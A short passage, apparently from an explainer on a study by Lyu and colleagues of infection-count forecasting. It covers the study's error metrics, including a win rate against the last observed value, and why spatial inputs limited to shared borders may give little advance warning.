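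Besides RMSE, Lyu and colleagues report a win rate, the share of forecasts that came closer to the outcome than the last value did. They also recalculate the errors without zeros and outliers.

Their results don't rule out that spatial information is useful. The models' only spatial input was which regions share a border, but people also carry infections by air and along commuting routes. Counts in neighbouring states often rise at about the same time, in which case a neighbour's count gives little advance warning.
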